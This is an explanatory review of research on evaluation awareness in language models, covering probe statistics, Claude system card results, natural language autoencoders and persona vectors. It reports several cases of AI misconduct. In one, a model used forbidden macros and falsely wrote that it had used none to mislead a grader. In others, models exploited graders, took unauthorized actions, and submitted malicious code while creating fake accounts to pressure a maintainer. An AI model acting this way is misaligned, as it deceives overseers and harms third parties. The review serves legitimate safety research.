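Suppose that neither a small model with four layers nor a large one with eight has any useful information along the probe direction. The AUROC at each layer would then vary randomly around 0.5.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.56 | | | | |
| Large model | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

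Both models' scores average exactly 0.50 across layers. The small model's best layer scores 0.56 and the large model's scores 0.64. The greatest distance from 0.5 is 0.08 for the small model (at layer 3) and 0.14 for the large one. Plotting these distances would show evaluation awareness growing by 75%, but the increase arises only because the large model has more layers, and so more chances for one to score far from 0.5 by luck.

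Real models have the same problem because larger ones usually have more layers. Llama 3.2 1B has 16, and the 70B Llama model has 80. The size of the effect depends on how much scores vary among layers that carry no information about testing. With 200 items of each kind, sampling error alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the best of 80 independent layers would average only 0.57. But the two kinds of item also differ in length, topic and format, so a direction unrelated to testing can still separate them. If this raised the standard deviation to 0.1, the best layer would average 0.68 for a 16-layer model and 0.74 for an 80-layer one. The true inflation is smaller because neighboring layers have similar activations, which reduces the effective number of tries.

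*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the largest replication so far, applied Nguyen and colleagues' method to 36 variants of open models. Its results suggest that probe performance varies widely. The best layer's AUROC averages 0.73 across the variants, but the mean over all layers averages 0.53 and is below 0.5 in a third of the variants. Nayan and colleagues interpret a large gap between the best layer and the mean as a sign that the signal is concentrated in a few layers. That may be right, but picking the highest of many noisy scores would produce the same gap.

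Choosing the layer on half of the items and scoring it on the other half would remove the inflation that comes from luck with particular items. It wouldn't remove inflation from differences in length or format, since those appear in both halves. To check for the latter, researchers can score many random directions at every layer, keep the best layer for each, and see how often they match the real probe's score.

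### A denser study finds no common trend

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested the power law on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2. It used the same questions, SAD items and method of choosing the best layer as the earlier studies. Manek also asked each model directly whether each SAD item was more likely to come from an evaluation or from deployment. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Depth in the table is the position of the best layer, from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end.

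| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
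| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

In Qwen 2.5, the signal rises up to 3 billion parameters, falls at 7 billion and then partly recovers. In Gemma 2, it falls steadily with size, from an AUROC of 0.756 to 0.586. The strongest signal comes from Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models. With 400 items, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.025, so the difference between the two largest Qwen models could easily be noise. The drop from 3B to 7B probably isn't noise, and the decline in Gemma 2 is much too large to be explained by it.

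The best layer also differs with model size. It is near the end of the network in Qwen 1.5B and 3B but within the first few layers in Qwen 14B and 32B. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the context of a prompt more abstractly and earlier in processing, while smaller ones need most of their layers to piece it together from local cues. However, the best layer is a fragile statistic, because if layers at opposite ends of the network have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can switch which one is best.

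Probe strength doesn't predict whether a model can identify a test when asked. Qwen 1.5B and 3B have the strongest signals in their family but answer slightly worse than chance. Llama 3.2 1B has the strongest signal of any model and answers at about chance, though it gave a usable answer for only 60% of the items. Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

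Manek tested the contamination argument on the SAD items themselves. In one test, each model was given the first 60% of an item and continued it. A model that had memorized the items should closely reproduce the rest, but overlap with the original text was low for every model and no higher for Qwen than for the others. In the other test, the SAD items were harder for all 11 models to predict than comparable items from another part of SAD, the opposite of what memorization would cause. These results undercut the specific reason for leaving Qwen out, though its training data may still have contained a lot of general discussion of AI testing.

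### Other replications

Nayan and colleagues' results fit neither study completely. In the chat-trained Gemma 3 models, the best AUROC rises with size, from 0.680 at 1B to 0.755 at 4B and 0.810 at 12B. This supports Chaudhary and colleagues in the family where they had the most data. The base versions show no such rise (0.761, 0.773 and 0.696). In Qwen 3, the 14B model scores lower than the 0.6B model with reasoning mode on or off.

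The comparison with Manek is also mixed. For the chat-trained Llama 3.2 models, Nayan and colleagues obtained 0.860 and 0.696, almost the same as Manek's 0.873 and 0.694. For Gemma 2, they found a slight increase from 2B to 9B, while Manek found a decline. Their best layer for the 9B model was layer 4, while Manek's was at the very end of the network. The best layer also moved from 20 to 4 in Qwen 3 8B when its reasoning mode was turned on, although this leaves the weights unchanged.

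A deeper problem is that test prompts tend to look different from ordinary ones. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish benchmark questions from real chat messages, then rewrote chat messages in benchmark formats such as multiple choice. The probes classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as evaluations, which shows how easily a probe can respond to a prompt's format rather than its purpose. For probes trained on both kinds of prompt in both formats, the figure fell to 7.2%. This second set of probes may partly have learned which datasets the prompts came from, since Devbunova tested them on prompts from the same four sources used in training.

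Devbunova trained probes differently from Nguyen and colleagues, so the result may not apply to their probes. Nayan and colleagues tested this more directly. They took probes built from contrasting questions and scored them on Devbunova's prompts, which vary format and purpose separately. For the chat-trained Gemma 3 models, the AUROCs were 0.745 at 1B, 0.673 at 4B and 0.728 at 12B. Gemma 3 had the clearest upward trend with size on SAD, but it shows no trend when the test controls for format.

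The type of probe can matter more than the size of the model. In the chat-trained Gemma 2 9B, the standard direction scored 0.707 on SAD. Nayan and colleagues also trained a classifier on SAD activations from the same model, which scored 0.996. The activations therefore contained almost all the information needed to sort the items, though much of it may have concerned format. The standard direction was derived from 203 yes-or-no questions, and its lower score reflects how well it lines up with the difference between SAD's two kinds of prompt. If the score rises or falls with model size, the cause could be a change in how well the direction lines up with that difference, with no change in how much the model has recognized.

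In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used a different probe on six newer models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built directions from 16 pairs of prompts that share a task but differ in whether the setting is a test, then scored them on separate datasets of real user messages and MASK, a benchmark for honesty. In every model, the best layer's AUROC exceeded 0.7 and random directions did worse, which is good evidence that the signal exists. But a prompt's probe score was only weakly related to whether the model mentioned being in a test. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models random directions correlated at least as strongly.

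Training stage seems to matter at least as much as size. Heidari and colleagues studied Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate checkpoints, at several stages of training. The base model's activations already separated tests from ordinary messages, and the separation improved after the first stage of chat training. From that stage on, the directions separating the two had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another (1 means identical), but only 0.72 with the base model's direction in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. A forecaster could reasonably reuse a direction between the later stages, but would need to refit one taken from the base model.

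The models' answers changed during training even though the probe direction stayed nearly fixed. In the 32B model, the share of answers with at least a weak sign of evaluation awareness was 0.9% for the base model, 3.4% after the first stage of chat training and 6.1% after reasoning training. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) reports that such statements roughly doubled between two 32B versions that differed only in about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Neither a curve fitted to model size nor the probe direction would have predicted this increase.

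Nayan and colleagues roughly estimated how model size and chat training relate to a model's ability to classify whole transcripts as evaluation or deployment. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 0.07 in AUROC. Chat training added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family.

### What would settle the disagreement

Chaudhary and colleagues' main plot and Manek's table have no models in common, so both could be right about the models they include. The two studies agree on Qwen 2.5, where neither found a steady increase and both located the best layer of the 32B model at about layer 2. They disagree partly about whether Qwen should count. If it does, the claim of a universal law fails regardless of the Gemma 3 results.

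Manek's table has enough data for a small version of the held-out test that Chaudhary and colleagues didn't report. A power law fitted to the five smaller Qwen models has an exponent of almost exactly zero and predicts an AUROC of 0.74 for the 32B model, against an actual 0.730. A power law fitted to the two smaller Gemma 2 models has an exponent of about −0.31 and predicts 0.61 for the 27B model, against an actual 0.586. Both predictions were within 0.03, but two successes are weak evidence, and the Qwen fit simply predicts no change with size. A single exponent for both families would have predicted less accurately, and the positive exponent that Chaudhary and colleagues' conclusion implies would have had the wrong sign for Gemma 2.

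A decisive study would run both sets of models through the same code, with at least four or five sizes per family. The researchers would choose each model's layer on separate items, keep the sign of the AUROC, and put random directions through the same selection. They would repeat the analysis on prompts that control for format. They would also publish a forecast for the largest model in each family before measuring it, as Ruan and colleagues did for benchmark scores. If AUROC still rose with size in Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 but not in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, it would be reasonable to conclude that growth depends on the family and that forecasters need a separate curve for each.

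This would still show only how the probe's score changes, not whether the score means the same thing in a much stronger model or whether the pattern holds for commercial models such as Claude, whose weights outside researchers can't examine.

### Factual self-awareness in the Pythia models

Researchers have tracked at least one other kind of self-knowledge across both model sizes and training checkpoints, with a better-controlled design. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) tested whether a model's activations before it answers can be used to predict if it will recall a fact correctly. The study used Pythia, a set of research models that differ in size but were trained on the same data.

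The researchers gave each model unfinished statements about films, songs, cities and football players, such as one ending just before a film director's name. They labeled a fact "known" if most of the correct answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most likely predictions, and "forgotten" if most were in the least likely 30% of its vocabulary. They trained a linear probe on 70% of the examples and tested it on the other 30%. The baseline in the table appears to be the accuracy of always guessing the more common label.

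| Pythia model | Test AUROC | Test accuracy | Baseline accuracy | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.551 | 82.2% | 82.2% | 0.0 points |
| 1.4B | 0.842 | 83.1% | 80.3% | 2.8 points |
| 6.9B | 0.857 | 82.7% | 74.6% | 8.1 points |
| 12B | 0.846 | 79.4% | 67.4% | 12.0 points |

The trend with model size depends on the measure. Tamoyan and colleagues plot the probe's gain over the baseline, which rises steadily with size. But the baseline falls as models grow, because larger models know more of the facts and the two labels become more balanced. The probe's own accuracy is slightly lower at 12B than at 70M. AUROC, which doesn't depend on that balance, jumps between 70M and 1.4B and then stays level. Tamoyan and colleagues conclude that the signal appears only once a model reaches some minimum size, and that beyond this size the signal's strength isn't proportional to scale.

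The signal follows a similar curve over training. Tamoyan and colleagues examined Pythia 1.4B every 5,000 steps from initialization to step 143,000. The probe's accuracy started at the baseline, rose quickly and leveled off early, although it rose more gradually on the test examples than on the training examples.

This study has an important advantage for forecasters over the work on evaluation awareness. Its labels depend on what each model can recall, so a high AUROC means that the activations predict something about that model's output. SAD's labels describe where a prompt comes from and are the same for every model, which may partly explain why a high score on SAD is of so little use in predicting how a model will respond. Extrapolation is still risky even with better labels. A line through the two smallest Pythia models would have predicted large further gains, but the AUROC at 12B was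 only 0.004 higher than at 1.4B.

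## Evaluation awareness tracked in successive commercial models

Anthropic measures the activations of its Claude models and publishes some of the results in system cards, the testing reports that accompany its releases. Several cards from September 2025 to September 2026 cover evaluation awareness. Together they are the closest thing to a version-by-version record of an internal measure in commercial models, but Anthropic changed its tools, scenarios and units during that period.

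### Comparing two snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more likely than its predecessors to mention that it was being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model reports such remarks or refusals in about 13% of transcripts from automated audits, in which one model plays out scenarios designed to draw bad behavior from another. AISI ran its own scenarios on an early checkpoint and found unprompted remarks about testing 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous references to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1.

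However, when AISI directly asked the snapshot to distinguish tests from real use, it did about as well as earlier models. Its ability to recognize tests had apparently stayed the same, while its disposition to mention them had grown. The number of such remarks can therefore rise without any change in what a model recognizes, which is one reason to examine its activations.

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers checked that the autoencoder also reconstructed activations well on other snapshots. They then ran an early post-training snapshot and the final model on the same material, averaged each feature's activation over all tokens, and ranked the features by how much this average increased between the two.

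A feature the researchers labeled "fake or suspicious content" increased more than any other on a set of honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. It was also among the top five on tests of blackmail, research sabotage and financial crime. Features for machine-generated text and for fiction ranked high on some of these tests too. On the honeypots, Anthropic measured activations only on the prompts, so the increase can't come from suspicions the model had already written down. Features barely changed on ordinary documents, which suggests the increase was specific to contrived scenarios or at least to chat-style prompts.

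This comparison has only two time points, and verbalized awareness also increased over training, so the internal change could have come before, during or after the behavioral one. To find out whether the internal change came first, and by how long, Anthropic would have had to take both measurements at snapshots in between.

Anthropic also exaggerated the difference between two models, using their logits (the scores from which a model picks its next token):

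amplified logits = new + α · (new − old)

At α = −1 this gives the old model, at α = 0 the new one, and at α = 1 it extrapolates past the new model by the full difference between the two. Amplifying the change from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 made remarks about testing more frequent and often earlier in the response. It also made the model blunter, and Anthropic suggests that measures against sycophancy, taken too far, might make a model rude. This is a crude form of extrapolation, and it would be interesting to compare an amplified model with the next release. But Anthropic used the method to expose rare behaviors, not to forecast, and α = 1 doesn't correspond to any particular amount of further training.

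### Inhibiting a direction

A stronger signal inside the network might have no effect on what the model does. To test for an effect, Anthropic inhibited directions associated with evaluation awareness by steering the activations the opposite way at every token:

new activation = old activation − c · d

Here d is the direction and c sets the strength. The researchers tried 14 directions, ten from the sparse autoencoder and four from contrasting prompts (the same idea as the standard probe). They then counted how often the model took a misaligned action such as deleting evidence.

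| Test | Verbalized awareness, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, direction inhibited | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

All 14 directions reduced verbalized awareness on the honeypots, and some also led to misaligned actions. As a control, the researchers inhibited ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones. This reduced verbalized awareness less and never produced a misaligned action, so the effect probably isn't just damage from steering.

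The size of the effect is much less certain. With 100 prompts, an observed rate of 8% is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%. It is also the highest of 14 results, and selecting the highest inflates the estimate, just as choosing the best layer inflates a probe's score. Anthropic also tuned the steering strength to make the effects as large as possible without garbling the output. The company acknowledges that steering may have weakened the model's reasoning, and that a direction could mix awareness with ethical behavior.

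Inhibition had a larger effect on an earlier snapshot. Inhibiting some directions raised its rate of misaligned honeypot actions above Sonnet 4's, which never happened with the final model. Anthropic concludes that some of the improvement during training came from evaluation awareness and some was independent of it.

In the experiment most relevant to forecasting, Anthropic sampled ten responses without steering from the earlier snapshot to each of the 100 honeypot prompts, then checked whether four of the awareness features could predict which responses would be misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the features did better than chance, but only weakly. They did even worse when the researchers used activations from the prompt alone, the only ones available before the model responds. A direction that changes behavior under strong steering can still be of little use for predicting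 what the model will do without steering.

### Turning activations into text

Both of these methods require somebody to pick out relevant directions and decide what they mean. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool developed at Anthropic that produces readable text instead. It consists of two language models. The activation verbalizer receives one activation vector h and writes a short explanation of it. The reconstructor receives only that explanation and tries to recover h. Training reduces the average error:

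error = ‖h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))‖²

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The researchers first fine-tune them on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, because the verbalizer produces nonsense without this step. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for explanations that help the reconstructor approximate the original vector. The share of variance recovered rises from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8.

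This procedure doesn't directly reward the verbalizer for being truthful, and its explanations often contain false details. For example, when given a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check only claims about the text, because nobody has ground truth for what a model believes.

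One experiment suggests that the explanations capture something the model uses. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt showing that even numbers would be rewarded. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token's activation, converted the original and edited explanations back into vectors, and added the difference between them to the model's activations at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Adding a random vector instead had less effect.

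The explanations can also give warning within a single response. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, the explanations mentioned that language well before the model switched to it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. But the researchers chose those transcripts because the switch had occurred, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

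### Latent awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 extended the inhibition experiments to tests of deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to measure latent awareness in the same model, on seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. They selected 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated an explanation for each token, and had another model judge whether each explanation showed awareness of being tested. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one explanation did. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

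Latent awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. In ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

The researchers treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor, but two cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, so a rate barely above 5% on a test is weak evidence of awareness. Counting a transcript as aware if any one of its 50 explanations is flagged also magnifies small errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, independently each time, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware, and at one in 100, about 40% would.

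The method can also miss awareness. On a blackmail test, it found less latent awareness than the model stated openly, apparently because the 50 randomly sampled tokens seldom fell within the few sentences where the model expressed suspicion.

The best evidence that the measurement tracks something real is that it changed as expected when researchers intervened. Steering the model toward evaluation awareness raised the measured rate on all six tests they tried, and steering away lowered it. Making the prompts of 11 tests more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same, although several differences were within noise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measurement only to compare tests or conditions, because a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

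### Turns and branches in Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. The model's *System Card* (2026) covers unverbalized evaluation awareness, experiments that inhibit it, and unverbalized grader awareness in training transcripts. Grader awareness is reasoning about whatever will score the model's work, such as a hidden test or another model.

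A secondhand summary of the card gives three rates, which are less certain than figures directly from Anthropic. Some awareness appeared in 7.6% of turns in the automated audits. No unverbalized awareness appeared in 71.3% of conversation branches, so 28.7% had at least some. About 0.3% of turns in real coding sessions showed latent awareness.

The first two rates are nearly a factor of four apart, though they describe the same audits. A turn is a single message from the model. A branch is one path through a conversation, because the auditing model can rewind to an earlier point and try something else. One aware turn makes the whole branch aware, so the branch rate is bound to be higher, and it grows with the length of the branch:

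P(branch aware) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the rate per turn and n is the number of turns, and the formula assumes awareness occurs independently in each turn. With p = 7.6%, a branch of four turns would show awareness 27% of the time and a branch of five turns 33% of the time. If the branches were much longer, the aware turns must have been concentrated in a minority of them. The two rates may also differ because the first covers awareness in general and the second covers only unverbalized awareness.

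Measuring awareness per conversation instead of per turn can hide the difference between tests and real use. Per turn, awareness was about 25 times as common in the audits as in the coding sessions. But by the same formula, a coding session of 100 turns with a rate of 0.3% per turn would have a 26% chance of containing at least one aware turn. Someone who compared only the shares of conversations with an aware turn could conclude that real users and auditors prompted awareness about equally often. A rate per conversation is therefore hard to interpret without the number of turns.

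According to the same summary, Anthropic also tried a contrastive probe on Mythos Preview, but its scores were noisy and correlated only weakly with those from the text-based method. Either at least one of the methods measures awareness poorly or the two measure different things, so a forecaster can't extend a series of probe scores with later scores from natural language autoencoders. Inhibiting the awareness directions modestly raised some kinds of misaligned behavior, much as it had in Sonnet 4.5.

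Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce an example of grader awareness from the Mythos Preview audit. A training task forbade macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its code saying it had used none. Explanations of the model's activations described the line as a way to mislead a grader, although neither its answer nor its written reasoning mentioned a grader.

### Grader awareness from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

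Anthropic releases its most capable models under two names. Fable is for general use, and Mythos is the same network with fewer safeguards, for approved customers. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic says the models show significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, and that they do not always verbalize this awareness or reasoning.

Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company's blog, attributes more specific figures to the card. In coding tasks where the risk of gaming the grader was high, about 24% of training episodes contained hidden awareness of being graded, and in 6% the model exploited it. The awareness affected how the model presented its work but not the code itself. These tasks were selected for their high risk, so the figures probably overstate the rate across all training.

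Verbalized evaluation awareness was significantly higher in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. Anthropic also found that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behavior only modestly.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes the only curve in this record that covers a training run, although it tracks what the model wrote and not its activations. Another Claude model read transcripts from throughout reinforcement learning and marked those in which Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader that the prompt hadn't mentioned.

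Short and long episodes had very different rates of grader awareness, and the mix of the two changed during training, so a single curve could have risen or fallen without any change in the model's tendency. Anthropic therefore plotted short and long episodes separately, for coding tasks and for other tasks. All four curves stayed fairly flat. Grader awareness was high from the start and appeared in most of the long coding episodes. In training tasks related to alignment, the rate was about 5% at the end of training.

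Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with another model version on the same tasks from 16 coding environments, using the same judge. The two models mentioned graders at similar rates. Forecasters need matched comparisons like this one, but Anthropic chose these environments because grader awareness was common in them.

Anthropic also examined activations with natural language autoencoders. A Claude-based investigator looked for differences between what the activations suggested and what the model wrote, using transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning. Most of the transcripts and all of the activations came from an early snapshot. The results therefore can't show how common each pattern was or whether it was still there in the released model.

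Some of the patterns suggest that a model doesn't always behave better when it recognizes a test. In one, the explanations indicated that the model recognized that the environment was fake and that it was being tested on whether it would refuse, but it complied. In another, it recognized an opportunity to take an unauthorized action and took it. Anthropic found the patterns consistent with those in earlier models and did not consider them a sign of significant misalignment.

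In one flagged conversation, the model responded well to a simulated user who had come to depend on it for emotional support over many months. The autoencoder produced phrases such as "reward-model scoring example" from various points in the conversation, although nobody had mentioned grading. Much later, the model briefly considered in its written reasoning whether the scenario was a roleplay or a test. This is a single hand-picked example of the internal reading coming before the verbalized one.

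### Do the readings form a trend?

The table lists the main readings in order of release, leaving out the inhibition experiments.

| Model | What was measured | Transcripts and training stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | verbalized evaluation awareness | automated audits | about 13% of transcripts |
| Sonnet 4.5 | "fake or suspicious content" feature | four misalignment tests, early snapshot against final model | among the five largest increases on each test |
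| Opus 4.6 | latent awareness in any of 50 explanations | 16 tests | above 5% on 10 tests |
| Mythos Preview (secondhand) | awareness per turn | automated audits | 7.6% |
| Mythos Preview (secondhand) | unverbalized awareness per branch | automated audits | 28.7% |
| Mythos Preview (secondhand) | latent awareness per turn | real coding sessions | about 0.3% |
| Mythos 5 (from Digital Applied) | hidden grader awareness | risky coding tasks during training | about 24% of episodes |
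| Mythos 5.1 | verbalized grader awareness | alignment tasks, end of training | about 5% |
| Mythos 5.1 | activations translated into text | flagged transcripts, early snapshot | list of patterns, no rate |

The internal readings in the table don't form a trend, because no two models have a reading from the same tool on the same scenarios. The last column also doesn't show that awareness peaked in Mythos 5 and then fell sharply in Mythos 5.1. The 24% for Mythos 5 is hidden awareness in tasks selected for risk, while the 5% for Mythos 5.1 is verbalized awareness in a different set of tasks.

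The evidence of a trend is better for verbalized awareness, because some testers used the same method on several models. Verbalized awareness rose steeply between Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 in both AISI's and Apollo's tests. It was higher in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, but Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was in line with previous models. It has risen overall since mid-2025, but too unevenly to extrapolate safely.

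Evaluation awareness also leaves gaps in the behavioral record. In a blog post, the software developer Willison (2025) quotes the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card, where Anthropic declined to report full results for a suite of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. The model had clearly verbalized awareness of being tested in all three, and Anthropic presumed that its unverbalized awareness was also high. Withholding the results was reasonable because they would have been misleading, but it removes a data point from the trend where the model's behavior under test is hardest to interpret.

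Results from natural language autoencoders are hard to compare across model versions, even when the scenarios stay fixed. Each new model needs its own verbalizer and reconstructor, and their quality varies. The pair for Opus 4.6 recovered less of the variance than the pairs for two smaller Claude models. A change in measured awareness between versions could therefore come from the autoencoder rather than the model. It would help to rerun the realism and steering checks on every version, and to report rates per turn and per conversation alongside a control group of real sessions.

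Comparisons between developers are harder still. In an audit that included OpenAI's GPT-5, Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly better for safety. But Anthropic couldn't tell how much evaluation awareness affected the result, since it generally had no access to the reasoning text of other developers' models, let alone their activations. Each company would have to measure its own models internally, and the results would be comparable only if the companies agreed on the scenarios and the unit of measurement.

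### When a falling curve is ambiguous

In July 2026, during a test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported no resulting harm and published a follow-up in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. When its researchers replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said that they were being tested.

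The fall in attacks might mean that the newer models are less inclined to attack. It might also mean that they recognize the test more often and behave better when they do. The overall rate is a mixture:

attack rate = P(aware) × (rate when aware) + P(unaware) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose two models both attack in 5% of runs when they recognize a test and in 40% when they don't. If the older model recognizes the test 20% of the time, its overall attack rate is 33%. If the newer one recognizes it 80% of the time, its rate is 12%. The measured rate has fallen by almost two thirds, but the two models would be equally likely to attack in a real setting that neither mistook for a test.

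Researchers can't separate the two explanations just by counting the runs in which a model mentions testing, because a model may recognize a test without saying so, as Opus 4.6's results on several tests suggest. Internal measurements could identify more of the aware runs, and researchers could then compare attack rates among the rest. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the runs in which a model doesn't recognize a test may differ in other ways that affect its behavior.

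AISI's replays also suggest that awareness may not explain everything. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower its attack rate, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. If it had attacked only because it thought the target was simulated, being told otherwise should have lowered the rate, unless the model didn't believe it.

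For a more direct test, researchers could suppress the awareness directions in both the older and the newer model and see whether the gap between their attack rates closes. Anthropic's results for Sonnet 4.5 are a rough example. On the honeypots, inhibiting the most effective direction closed most of the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4, but on research sabotage, inhibition closed very little of it. Evaluation awareness may therefore account for much of the improvement on the honeypots but probably not on research sabotage. Researchers could not have seen this difference from the two falling behavioral curves.

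## Trait directions as early signs of a change in character

Besides directions for evaluation awareness, researchers have built directions for dispositions such as malice or sycophancy, hoping that a change in a model's character will show in its activations before it shows in its answers. Activations do shift along some of these directions while a behavioral test still reads 0%. But the best-known example measures this lead by the amount of bad training data rather than by training time, which makes the result less impressive.

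### Extracting a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction associated with a character trait. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard way of extracting one. The researchers give a chat model two opposing instructions, for example to be evil and to be helpful, and have it answer the same questions under each. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers discard those that don't show the intended trait. The persona vector is the mean activation over the remaining trait answers minus the mean over the remaining opposite ones.

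*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) follows this protocol with 20 questions and five phrasings of each instruction, which gives 100 answers per side. A judge gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for the trait and one for coherence.

The filter is needed because chat models often refuse to play an evil character, and including those refusals would make the "evil" average partly describe polite refusal. But if a model can't be prompted to show a trait, the filtered protocol yields no vector for it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open-weight models, found traits that the standard protocol couldn't extract but that researchers could recover using a vector from a related fine-tuned model. A failed extraction is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the trait.

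### From the vector to a forecast

Chen, Arditi and colleagues use the persona vector in two ways, one of which is a forecast. The other, simpler use compares a model before and after fine-tuning. They average the model's activations just before it answers a set of questions, and measure how far fine-tuning moved that average along the vector. Across many fine-tuning datasets, this shift correlated with how strongly the fine-tuned model showed the trait, with coefficients from 0.76 to 0.97 for evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

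As a control, the researchers correlated each trait with shifts along the other traits' vectors. The coefficients ranged from 0.34 to 0.86. The matching vector generally did better, but the two ranges overlap, so a mismatched vector sometimes predicted one trait about as well as a matching vector predicted another. Datasets that teach one bad trait tend to teach others. These correlations also describe models that have already changed, and a developer can test a finished model directly.

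The forecast comes from projecting the training data onto the vector before any training. For each training prompt, the researchers take the activations for the answer in the dataset and for the answer the model would have given by itself:

projection difference = average of (h(dataset answer) − h(model's own answer)) · d

Here d is the persona vector scaled to length 1. If activations had only two dimensions, with a mean of (4, 5) for evil answers and (1, 1) for helpful ones, the persona vector would be (3, 4) and d would be (0.6, 0.8). If a dataset's answers averaged (3, 3) and the model's own answers averaged (1, 2), their scores would be 4.2 and 2.2, and the projection difference would be 2.0. Subtracting the score of the model's own answers removes the prompts' contribution. For example, a set of questions about poisons might score high on an evil vector even when all the answers are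 responsible.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain why a quantity like this could predict behavior far from the training topic. Fine-tuning changes weights, but its effect can be close to that of steering, which adds the same multiple of d to the activations on every prompt. The score along d then rises by the same amount even on prompts unrelated to the training topic. Beckmann and Butlin argue that training a model to delete files can't plausibly create new malicious ways of answering medical questions, so these must already exist in the weights, and the shift makes them accessible. Fine-tuning also has other effects, and the projection captures only the change along d.

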